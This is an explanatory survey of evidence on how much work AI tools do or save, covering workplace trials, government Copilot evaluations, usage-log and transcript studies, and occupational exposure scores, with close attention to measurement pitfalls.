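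Cui and colleagues note that their gain resembles the one in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. That study found that an AI assistant helped workers resolve 14–15% more problems per hour, and novices 34% more, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The company introduced the assistant in stages and did not choose the order at random, so the study is not a randomized trial, though people often cite it alongside them. If the company had started with teams that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high.

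Newer employees at Microsoft also seemed to gain more from Copilot. They completed 39% more pull requests with it, compared with 13% more for longer-serving developers, though this difference could be due to chance. Engineers can therefore make very different claims about the same tool without exaggerating.

### Being offered a tool and using it

Companies that give people a tool usually don't force them to use it. In the first two weeks of Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails the following February raised this to 42.5%. At Alibaba, workers with access to the assistant used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and 18% never used it.

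Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that random assignment is meant to remove. At Alibaba, the workers who used the assistant most tended to have lower ratings and longer chats before the trial, so a simple comparison could have made a helpful tool look harmful. Researchers instead compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. This gives the effect per offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. They can then calculate

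effect per user = effect per offer ÷ share of people who use the tool because of the offer.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The trial followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers for about six months, and Microsoft's software recorded what they and the comparison group did.

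Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. The offer of Copilot reduced this by 1.29 hours, and by an estimated 3.56 hours for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dividing 1.29 by 3.56 shows that the offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users. Dividing the trial's other results by 0.36 also gives the effect per regular user. For example, the offer gave people 1.44 more hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, which is 4.0 hours per regular user, close to the published 3.96.

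This calculation assumes that Copilot had no effect on anyone who used it less regularly. But over 90% of the workers who received it tried it at least once, and the calculation counts any time that occasional users saved as time saved by regular users. If everyone who tried it had saved the same amount, the saving per user would be about 1.4 hours (1.29 ÷ 0.9). The figure for regular users is probably between 1.4 and 3.6 hours.

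The way the software measures time adds some doubt. It ends an email session only after a gap of 15 minutes, so if someone spends an hour writing a report and opens an email every ten minutes, it counts the whole hour as email. If Copilot leads her to read all six emails at once, her recorded email time will drop sharply even if reading them takes as long as before. Dillon and colleagues found that users did group their email into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may come from this grouping.

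Time in meetings did not clearly change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change their own email habits but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Users replied to about as many email conversations as before and did not clearly complete more documents. The trial shows that people spent less time on email, but not that they produced more. This may help explain why Danish payroll records show no effect on pay.

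A manager considering licenses for everyone should look at the effect per person offered the tool, while a worker who already plans to use it every day should look at the effect per user. In the early months of the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, before the comparison groups had access, the estimated increase in pull requests was 4.7% per person offered the tool and 20.2% per user. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and a company that advertised only the larger one would lead buyers to expect too much.

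### The UK government's 26 minutes a day

In June 2025 the UK government announced that civil servants with Microsoft 365 Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. The figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial with 20,000 staff at 12 organizations in the last three months of 2024. The trial had no comparison group. Near the end, users estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The average uses the midpoint of each range and counts the top answer as 60 minutes.

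Twenty-six minutes is 5.4% of an eight-hour day, the same share that American users reported saving in late 2024. But only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while usage data showed that about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those who didn't answer saved nothing, the average saving would be about nine minutes. The Government Digital Service warned readers to consider such self-reported savings alongside other research on their real value.

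The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating organizations, asked its 1,000 Copilot license holders to keep a diary of each task they did with Copilot during one week in November 2024 (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). About 70% of them had volunteered for a license, and the department had chosen the others at random. Of the 1,000, 32% returned diaries.

For each task, people recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department then made a correction that most surveys don't, counting the time spent as a loss if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if a summary took ten minutes with Copilot and would have taken 30 without it, the department would count a saving of 20 minutes if the person used the summary and a loss of ten if they threw it away. This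 treats failed attempts sensibly, but it ignores any value that new tasks have.

After these corrections, the department found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on writing. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five people without it do set tasks, to check for bias in the diaries. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that users produced slides more than seven minutes faster, but that the slides were worse and needed corrections. Eleven people are too few for a reliable average, but watching them revealed a quality problem that asking only about minutes saved would have missed.

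The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This is only weak evidence against the 26 minutes, because the department did not measure its staff's total output and so had little chance of detecting a gain of a few percent. Its evaluation is better evidence about where Copilot helps than about how much it helps overall.

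A third evaluation falls between the two. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) surveyed Copilot users and a comparison group, and adjusted statistically for differences between them. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that the department estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day. That is 4% of an eight-hour day, but the estimate still relies on what people said about their own time.

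### Product design with a stopwatch

A more recent trial measured time directly, but outside the workplace. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026), the design software company Figma tested its own tool, Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written instructions. The 50 product designers and 50 product managers in the trial all attempted the same three changes to a social media app, and half of each group could use the tool. Moderators from an outside firm timed the participants and checked their results against a picture of the finished design.

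Participants with Figma Make took 27% less time in total, or about 20% less when each task was weighted equally. Product managers, who used Figma less often in their normal jobs, took 35% less time in total. For designers, the saving was 17% in one analysis and indistinguishable from zero in another. They clearly saved time only on the hardest task, an interactive comment box. A designer and a product manager could therefore honestly disagree about whether the tool saves time.

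These figures include only people who finished, which can hide part of the benefit, because many more product managers finished the hardest task with Figma Make. Suppose two people each finish a task in 20 minutes without AI and a third gives up. With AI, the first two take 15 minutes each and the third finishes in 36. The average among those who finish rises from 20 minutes to 22, although AI helped all three.

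### The share of work that these results support

Converting these results into time savings lets us compare them with share claims. If output per hour rises by a fraction g, the same work takes 1/(1 + g) of the original time, a saving of g/(1 + g). A 26% increase in output is therefore a 21% time saving.

| Trial | Tool and period | Measured effect | Equivalent time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | customer service agent, 2024 | chats 3.2% shorter | about 3% of chat time, per offer |
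| Cui and colleagues | code completion, 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests | 21% of coding time, per user |
| Dillon and colleagues | office assistant, 2023–2024 | 1.29 fewer hours of email | 3% of a 40-hour week, per offer |
| Dillon and colleagues | office assistant, 2023–2024 | 3.56 fewer hours of email | 9% of a 40-hour week, per regular user |
| Stewart and colleagues | design tool, 2026 | 20% less time | 20% of time on three set tasks, per offer |

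The savings on a whole job are smaller than those on particular tasks. If coding takes half of a developer's week and AI cuts her coding time by 21%, it frees only about 10% of her week.

None of these results comes close to supporting the claim that AI does half of someone's work, if that means it saves half of her time. Saving half would require doubling her output per hour, and even the top of the interval for the coding assistant, a 46% increase, is equivalent to a time saving of only 32%. But the results are compatible with AI assisting with a large share of the work, since a developer could accept suggestions all day and still complete only a quarter more pull requests. They also can't show that an engineer is wrong if she says in late 2026 that agents do half of her work, because none of these trials gave agents to engineers.

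### Why the effects today may differ

Newer tools seem to have much larger effects on how much code people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Code completion raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

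The study was not randomized, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with equally active developers and found no difference in trends before adoption. Even so, their estimate for code completion is well above the 14% increase in commits that Cui and colleagues measured in the company trials, which has a 95% interval extending only to 33%. Public projects may differ from company work, or the method may still overstate the effects. The increase from one generation of tools to the next is harder to attribute to these problems because it is so large.

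However, the same data show that counting small steps can exaggerate the gain in finished work. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose by 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to people still having to review code and prepare releases. A trial that counts commits or pull requests could therefore underestimate the effect of today's tools while overestimating how much useful software they add.

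Better scores on coding tests don't guarantee a larger effect at work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that randomized field experiments have compared working with AI to working without it. Those experiments don't show how much an employee gains when a company replaces one model with a better one.

Trials can also understate AI's effect, partly because they are short. Alibaba's workers used the assistant more as the four weeks went on, so they may not have reached its full benefit. In the Microsoft 365 trial, only about 12% of a typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot, so teams had little opportunity to reorganize their work. The comparison group could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, which would make the measured effect of Copilot smaller than the effect of having AI at all. Short trials can also overstate AI's benefit, because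 they end before anyone has to maintain the code that AI wrote.

Companies tend to try AI first where they expect it to do well. Alibaba gave its agent only standardized problems, and applying the 16.8% reduction from those chats to all of customer service would overstate the saving fivefold. The firms in the Microsoft 365 trial had volunteered to be early adopters, and may have recruited workers who were likely to make good use of the AI.

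*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that a company can randomize access to AI among its employees, but researchers can rarely randomize it among companies. A trial inside one firm can't show what happens when the whole firm changes how it hires and organizes people around AI. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because the early adopters in that study were already hiring more people each month before GitHub Copilot existed.

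## Usage logs and transcripts

A usage log is software's record of what users and AI tools did. Unlike the workplace trials, logs can cover current tools soon after their release, and they can include a million conversations at a time. But logs don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. In the studies below, an AI model estimates that time.

### From conversations to tasks

For example, researchers on Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, draw a random sample of conversations and have Claude match each one to an O\*NET task, so they don't have to read private chats. Claude also answers set questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, whether it succeeded and how long a professional would have needed. The researchers then combine the answers for each task and use wage data to work out how much the task matters to the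 economy.

The timing of the sample can affect the result. The earlier reports each used a single week of data. When Anthropic (2026) sampled every day for its June report, it found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have greatly exaggerated how much accounting work AI does.

A conversation that matches an occupational task isn't necessarily part of anyone's job. For example, a student's essay can match the same O\*NET task as a professional writer's article. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) found that 46% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, were for work in November 2025, while 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework.

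The number of tasks can also grow without more work getting done. *Learning curves*, the March report by Anthropic (2026), explains that the coding agent Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks.

In 32% of the chats from November 2025, the user gave an instruction and Claude completed the task with little back-and-forth. The log is the same whether the user then copies the answer and spends an hour verifying it or never reads it, so this figure isn't a reliable measure of the share that was fully delegated.

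### The 80% time saving

Tamkin and McCrory applied this method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations in a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. For each conversation, they had Claude estimate how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%. The estimated saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports. At the extreme, Claude estimated that curriculum planning took users 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

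To check the estimates, Tamkin and McCrory first varied the wording of the question on 1,800 conversations and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the answers. Claude's answers are therefore consistent, but they could be consistently wrong, as a survey respondent's could. They then tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects for which developers had recorded both their advance estimates and the actual time taken.

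| Who estimated | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation between logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| the developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code, but it still did fairly well at ranking tasks by length. It tended to overestimate how long tasks would take, especially short ones, though it underestimated long ones. If a task would take 30 minutes by hand and takes 15 with AI, but Claude thinks it would take an hour by hand, it will report a saving of 75% instead of 50%.

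The test covered only software, and only the time without AI. For the time with AI, Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that transcripts leave out any work the user does after leaving the chat. If the user in the average case spends another 27 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task takes 45 minutes instead of 18, and the saving falls from 80% to 50%. They suggest that this unrecorded work and the older models used in randomized trials may help explain why those trials have usually found smaller savings.

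### How 80% becomes 17%

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory weighted the gain on each O\*NET task by the task's share of US wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that were missing from their sample. METR summarizes the calculation in one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast, so the gain in output is about

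0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177,

which METR gives as roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that AI would take ten years to reach everyone, and dividing by ten gives their own headline figure of 1.8% a year. The 17% is therefore a projection for an economy in which everyone uses the AI of late 2025 for these tasks. Nobody has measured a gain of that size.

The logarithm comes from assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks AI speeds up. If they did only their old tasks, Amdahl's law would give a gain of about 10% from the same figures.

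METR points out that an estimate weighted by old tasks would normally be too low, but it thinks this one is too high. An O\*NET task is a group of smaller tasks, and people probably use a chatbot for the ones that suit it best. Suppose a translator spends ten hours a week translating, one on routine paragraphs and nine on contracts. She uses a chatbot only for the paragraphs, which now go five times as fast. A log of her chats shows a fivefold speed-up on translation, but the same ten hours of work now takes her 9.2 hours, a 9% speed-up.

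The log would be even more misleading if she also started translating paragraphs that nobody needed before. This could happen, but METR doesn't estimate how much people switch tasks in this way. Tamkin and McCrory had already conceded that people probably choose tasks they expect Claude to be useful for.

Anthropic's January report revised the estimate to answer two other criticisms, that AI often fails and that the tasks it doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. It used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million requests that companies' own software had sent to Claude. Anthropic got these results:

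| Assumption | Gain in annual productivity growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| estimated speed-ups as they stand | 1.8 |
| adjusted for success rates | 1.2 (chats), 1.0 (companies' software) |
| tasks within a job are hard to substitute (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| both of these | 0.8 (chats), 0.6 (companies' software) |
| tasks within a job are easy to substitute (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
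| rare tasks included, no other adjustment | about 5 |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the treatment of rare tasks. Anthropic counted a task only if it appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8. The cutoff is also roughly proportional to the first study's, which was 15 conversations out of 100,000. But counting every task that appeared in at least 15 of the million conversations nearly triples the estimate, because many more tasks then count as sped up.

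The adjustment for success may be too small. Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each speed-up by the task's success rate. At the average rate for chats, 67%, a fivefold speed-up becomes 2.9-fold. But if the other 33% of attempts fail completely, the user has to do those tasks by hand after spending time on the chat. A 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes with AI then takes an average of 18 + 0.33 × 90, or about 48 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.9-fold. Anthropic's method makes more sense if people use AI for the parts of a task that it does well and do the other parts themselves.

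None of these adjustments resolves METR's objection. The January report, published before METR's note, still assumes that every task within an O\*NET group gets the same speed-up, as METR observes.

### Coding sessions from seven METR employees

METR tried a similar method on a group small enough to question, analyzing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. To estimate the time each person spent, it counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if the person was directing several agents. The estimate could be too high, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or too low, because half an hour spent reading code without typing a message isn't counted.

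One OpenAI model summarized the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI. METR told the second model to count only successful work. Rejected and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agents had introduced. METR then divided each person's estimated time without AI by their time with AI to get a time savings factor.

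| Person | Agents running at once (average) | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

METR gives the range as 1.5 to 13 after allowing for statistical uncertainty. People who ran more agents at once had higher factors, which suggests that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate how much AI can help them. But the highest figure is hard to accept as a measure of useful work, because multiplying person A's hours by the factor gives about 130 hours of engineering per day, or more than three working weeks.

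Some of this was probably work that nobody would have done by hand. In the most extreme session, person A typed two messages and an agent evaluated 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a person 13 hours, which gave a factor of 196. Someone without AI might have looked at three of the tools and picked one. In another check, which covered eight pull requests by one employee, the employee said that about 47% of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI.

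### When people gave lower estimates than the logs

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four people estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the finished pull requests and issues. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and the correlation between logarithms was 0.83. Developers' estimates had a lower correlation, 0.67, in Tamkin and McCrory's test, but those developers were predicting recorded times. METR compared the judge's estimates only with other estimates, so both sets could be too high.

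In most of the 34 cases, the judge gave a longer time than the person did. METR suggests several reasons. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It assessed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone undid it and started again in a new session. It also estimated times for a general software engineer, whereas METR's staff specialize in their work and are faster at it.

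METR also asked several of the seven, at the end of a day or the next morning, how many times faster they had completed that day's Claude Code work than they would have without it. All of them gave a lower factor than the one estimated from their transcripts, and most of their answers were below that estimate's 90% confidence interval. A company that replaced its staff survey with an automatic analysis of transcripts might therefore exaggerate the speedup more than before. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

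This result comes from a few people over a few days, and METR's employees know better than most that developers can overestimate AI's benefits. The result also doesn't prove that their estimates were right, because nobody timed them doing the same work without AI. METR proposes testing the transcript method against a randomized trial, which would show how inaccurate each measure is.

### A fourfold speed-up for half the day

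Even an accurate speedup factor applies only to the hours a person spends with the tool. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. It puts her total uplift at only 2.5. This is correct if she has already adapted her day to AI, since her current work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without it and now takes 8.

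The answer is different if she spent the four hours coding before AI. That coding now takes one hour, so the work in her old day takes five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6. If she spent half her day coding before AI and still does, the uplift is 1.6 on her old tasks and 2.5 on her new ones. She now produces four times as much code and gets as much from meetings as before. If value is the square root of the two multiplied together, as in METR's earlier examples, it has doubled.

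The same calculation shrinks the factors in the table. Person D was 3.9 times as fast for two hours a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is an uplift of about 1.7 on new tasks. It applies only to the 11 days in January when D used Claude Code.

### How to count a successful session

A log can show that a session took place, but a model has to judge whether it achieved anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like. Anthropic had Claude judge the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections.

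Other definitions give very different rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. Claude judged each session, then looked for firm evidence such as passing tests, saved code or a user's explicit confirmation.

| Sessions | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, open-ended tasks, May 2026 | clear success without corrections | 76% |
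| Claude Code users, sessions that produced code, October 2025 – April 2026 | judged a success, with firm evidence | 29–34% |
| the same sessions | at least partly successful | 88–89% |
| Claude.ai chats, November 2025 | judged a success | 67% |
| requests from companies' software, November 2025 | judged a success | 49% |

The second and third rows describe the same sessions, so changing the definition of success can by itself nearly triple the rate. The strict definition probably misses many real successes, because satisfied users often leave without saying so. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, which Anthropic suggests may be partly because managers are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. The low rate for companies' software is hard to interpret, because Anthropic could see only one request and one response at a time, even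 if these came from the middle of a longer exchange.

When Claude judges its own programming work, it may miss the same kinds of errors it makes when writing code. Anthropic compared its judge for the January report with a human researcher on a small set of chats and found it accurate enough to show general patterns, though not exact. The rise from 26% to 76% is too large to dismiss as judging error, although Anthropic warns that shifts in the workload can also change the rate in the short term.

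The 76% covers only the open-ended problems that engineers bring to Claude, so it isn't the share of all open-ended work that AI does. People mostly use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed. If engineers bring half of their open-ended problems to Claude and it solves 76% of those, it solves 38% of the total. The rate also depends on the user. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users, or three to four points more often on comparable tasks. They may have learned to use Claude better, or those who had little success may have stopped using it.

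### Work that logs don't record

Logs from one product omit the work people do without AI and the work they do with other tools. METR left out its staff's use of chatbots and other coding agents. As programmers moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, coding made up a smaller share of the chat logs, even though people were not using AI less for coding. Gaps like these may help explain why users in Anthropic's June survey said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic had observed in its logs for their occupations.

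AI can also change the amount of work outside the logs. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A log of coding sessions would show the faster coding but not the extra meetings.

Agents make it especially easy to confuse activity with work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An hour of an agent's time may produce more than an hour of a person's work, or nothing at all, so this ratio doesn't show that AI does 86% of the work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so much of it may go unread.

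Transcripts also don't show what happens to the output. Anthropic says it can't tell whether people use the code from a session or throw it away. An employer can find out by linking its logs to its codebase. Wilmers and colleagues did this and found that Anthropic deleted or reverted code written by agents about as often as code written by people, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. This is good evidence against the idea that most of the extra code is soon discarded. But the deletion rate doesn't count bugs that someone fixes by editing the code, and useless code can survive because nobody looks at it.

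Value is the hardest thing to measure from a log. Anthropic approximated it by estimating what each Claude Code session would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimate is useful for tracking changes over time, which is how Anthropic mainly uses it, but it doesn't measure what the work is worth to a user who would never have paid a freelancer to do it. METR suggests asking people how much AI adds to the value of their output, as it did in its survey of 349 technical workers.

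## Occupational exposure scores

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers can calculate one from a list of tasks without observing anyone at work, so scores exist even for occupations that hardly appear in usage logs. Many scores look like percentages of a job, which makes it tempting to cite them as evidence for claims about how much of the job AI does.

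The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It classifies tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs for them, with no loss of quality. If a chatbot can do this by itself, the task has direct exposure. If that would require building software around the model, the task has exposure with added software. All other tasks have no exposure. People and GPT-4, then a new model, each applied these definitions to O\*NET's tasks.

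### A score built by hand

Consider a hypothetical market research analyst with five tasks, rated by the 2023 definitions:

| Task | O\*NET type | Hours a week | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write reports on findings | core | 6 | direct | a chatbot can write text to instructions |
| draft survey questions | supplemental | 4 | direct | a chatbot can generate questions |
| collect recent news about competitors | supplemental | 8 | with added software | the model can't look up recent facts |
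| analyze the company's sales records | core | 12 | with added software | the model needs access to company data |
| interview customers in person | core | 10 | none | the task depends on human contact |

If D is the share of tasks with direct exposure and S the share that need added software, Eloundou and colleagues' three measures are

α = D, β = D + 0.5S, ζ = D + S.

They also give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Other researchers weight tasks by estimates of the time they take. The analyst's score depends on both choices:

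| Weighting of tasks | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| core tasks count double | 38% | 56% | 75% |
| by hours | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The same five ratings therefore give scores from 25% to 80%.

### From exposed tasks to hours saved

The analyst's score of "60% exposed" is β, which gives half credit for tasks that need additional software, and that software may not exist. The score is therefore not a share of her tasks, nor is it the share of her work that AI does, though readers may mistake it for that. If AI exactly halves the time for her two directly exposed tasks, she saves 5 of her 40 hours, or 12.5%. If her employer also buys software that halves the time for the next two, she saves a total of 15 hours, or 37.5%.

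In general,

time saving = exposed share of hours × part of those hours in which she uses AI × reduction in time.

Suppose 60% of someone's working hours go to exposed tasks, she uses AI for half of those hours, and it halves the time that work takes. She saves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of her working hours. She could save more, because a task counts as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes. She could also save nothing, because an exposure score doesn't measure whether she uses AI.

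### Ratings made for the AI of 2023

In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. For the 19% figure, they counted tasks that would need added software as half exposed. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but the share rose to as much as 49% when all the software people might build was included.

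*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings to count the US workers in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million if tasks that need added software get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't determine the right amount of credit, because that depends on how much software that hasn't been built yet should count today.

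These ratings describe the AI of early 2023. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of context and knew no facts from the past year. Current chatbots can search the web, so the analyst's news task would now have direct exposure. If her tasks are weighted equally, this change alone raises her α from 40% to 60% and her β from 60% to 70%.

Yet researchers still use the old scores. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace them through later studies and argue that these studies often omit the limitations Eloundou and colleagues stated. Humlum and Vestergaard, for example, used the scores to choose which Danish occupations to study. This is a modest use because it requires only that chatbots can help with some of the work in those occupations.

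Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, assuming a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. They combined the ratings using weights fitted to Claude usage data. The score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while the scores for general pediatricians and court reporters fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and from 0.96 to 0.21, respectively. The average across occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.245 even though AI had become far more capable, mainly because the newer models gave much less credit for software that doesn't exist yet. Fitting the weights to Claude data also lowered the scores, so the change doesn't measure AI progress.

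### Scores based on abilities, patents and use

Other researchers estimate exposure without rating tasks one by one. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started with the abilities that each occupation requires and asked how well AI can replicate them. Their scores run from roughly −2 to 2 and have no natural unit, so they can rank occupations but can't be read as a percentage of anyone's work. Webb (2020) compared job tasks with the text of patents, assuming that an occupation is more exposed if inventors have patented technology that does similar things. But many patents never become products that workers use.

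Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduced a score based partly on observed use. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task counts only if it appeared at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude and its 2023 β was at least 0.5. Each task that counts gets a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if people more often have Claude carry out the task than help with it.

Because of the second condition, a task with no exposure in the 2023 ratings always scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. The two scores therefore agree partly by construction. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about such hybrid scores and doesn't accept them as independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

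Anthropic's raw usage data provide a better check. Tasks with direct exposure make up only about 14% of all tasks in GPT-4's ratings, but they accounted for 68% of Claude use. Tasks with no exposure accounted for 3%. The 2023 ratings were evidently right about many of the tasks people would bring to a chatbot, but the usage data don't measure how many workers do so.

### A survey of AI use by task

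Bick and colleagues measured this directly in their survey of what work generative AI does, published in August 2026. They questioned about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, including 13,920 employed people in total. The sample came from an online panel, but they matched and weighted it to resemble the population. Earlier rounds also agreed with government surveys on characteristics they had not used for matching, such as job tenure and working from home.

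Each worker typed in their occupation. The survey then showed the ten most important O\*NET activities for that occupation and asked which ones the worker did, and which of those AI regularly helped with. Workers did 4.7 of the ten on average. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call the pattern of adoption "widespread but shallow". Over the four rounds, more than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of tasks had rates of at least 50%. The highest rate for any detailed task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

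Among software developers, 79% used AI for at least part of their job. This is a share of people, so it doesn't mean AI does 79% of software development. Even the rates for single tasks don't show how much of each task AI did or how much time it saved.

The survey also allowed Bick and colleagues to test how well exposure scores predict where people use AI. The following table gives the share of the variation in adoption rates that each score explains:

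| Score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and co-authors | 53% | not available |
| Webb | 23% | not available |
| suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 2018) | under 1% | not available |

The best scores explain about half of the differences between occupations. The narrowest measure, α, does badly, probably in part because it describes a chatbot without the web search and other tools that workers had by 2025.

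Large errors remain even with ζ. It predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. For customer service representatives, it predicted 61%, but the actual figure was 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality, compliance rules and fixed procedures hold back AI use in these occupations, and that some workers may lack the skills or incentives to use it. People with more freedom in their work often used AI more than predicted. For example, 71% of special education teachers used it, compared with a prediction of 39%.

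Some of the unexpected results may be sampling noise. The survey also put construction equipment operators at 61%, three times the prediction, but the published figures include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents and a true rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

Scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains only about 18% of the variation between workers, and the scores explain 8% or 9%. When Bick and colleagues looked at each worker's individual tasks, the task explained 11% of the variation in AI use, and the task and the worker's identity together explained 44%. Two analysts with the same job can therefore correctly report very different shares of work done by AI.

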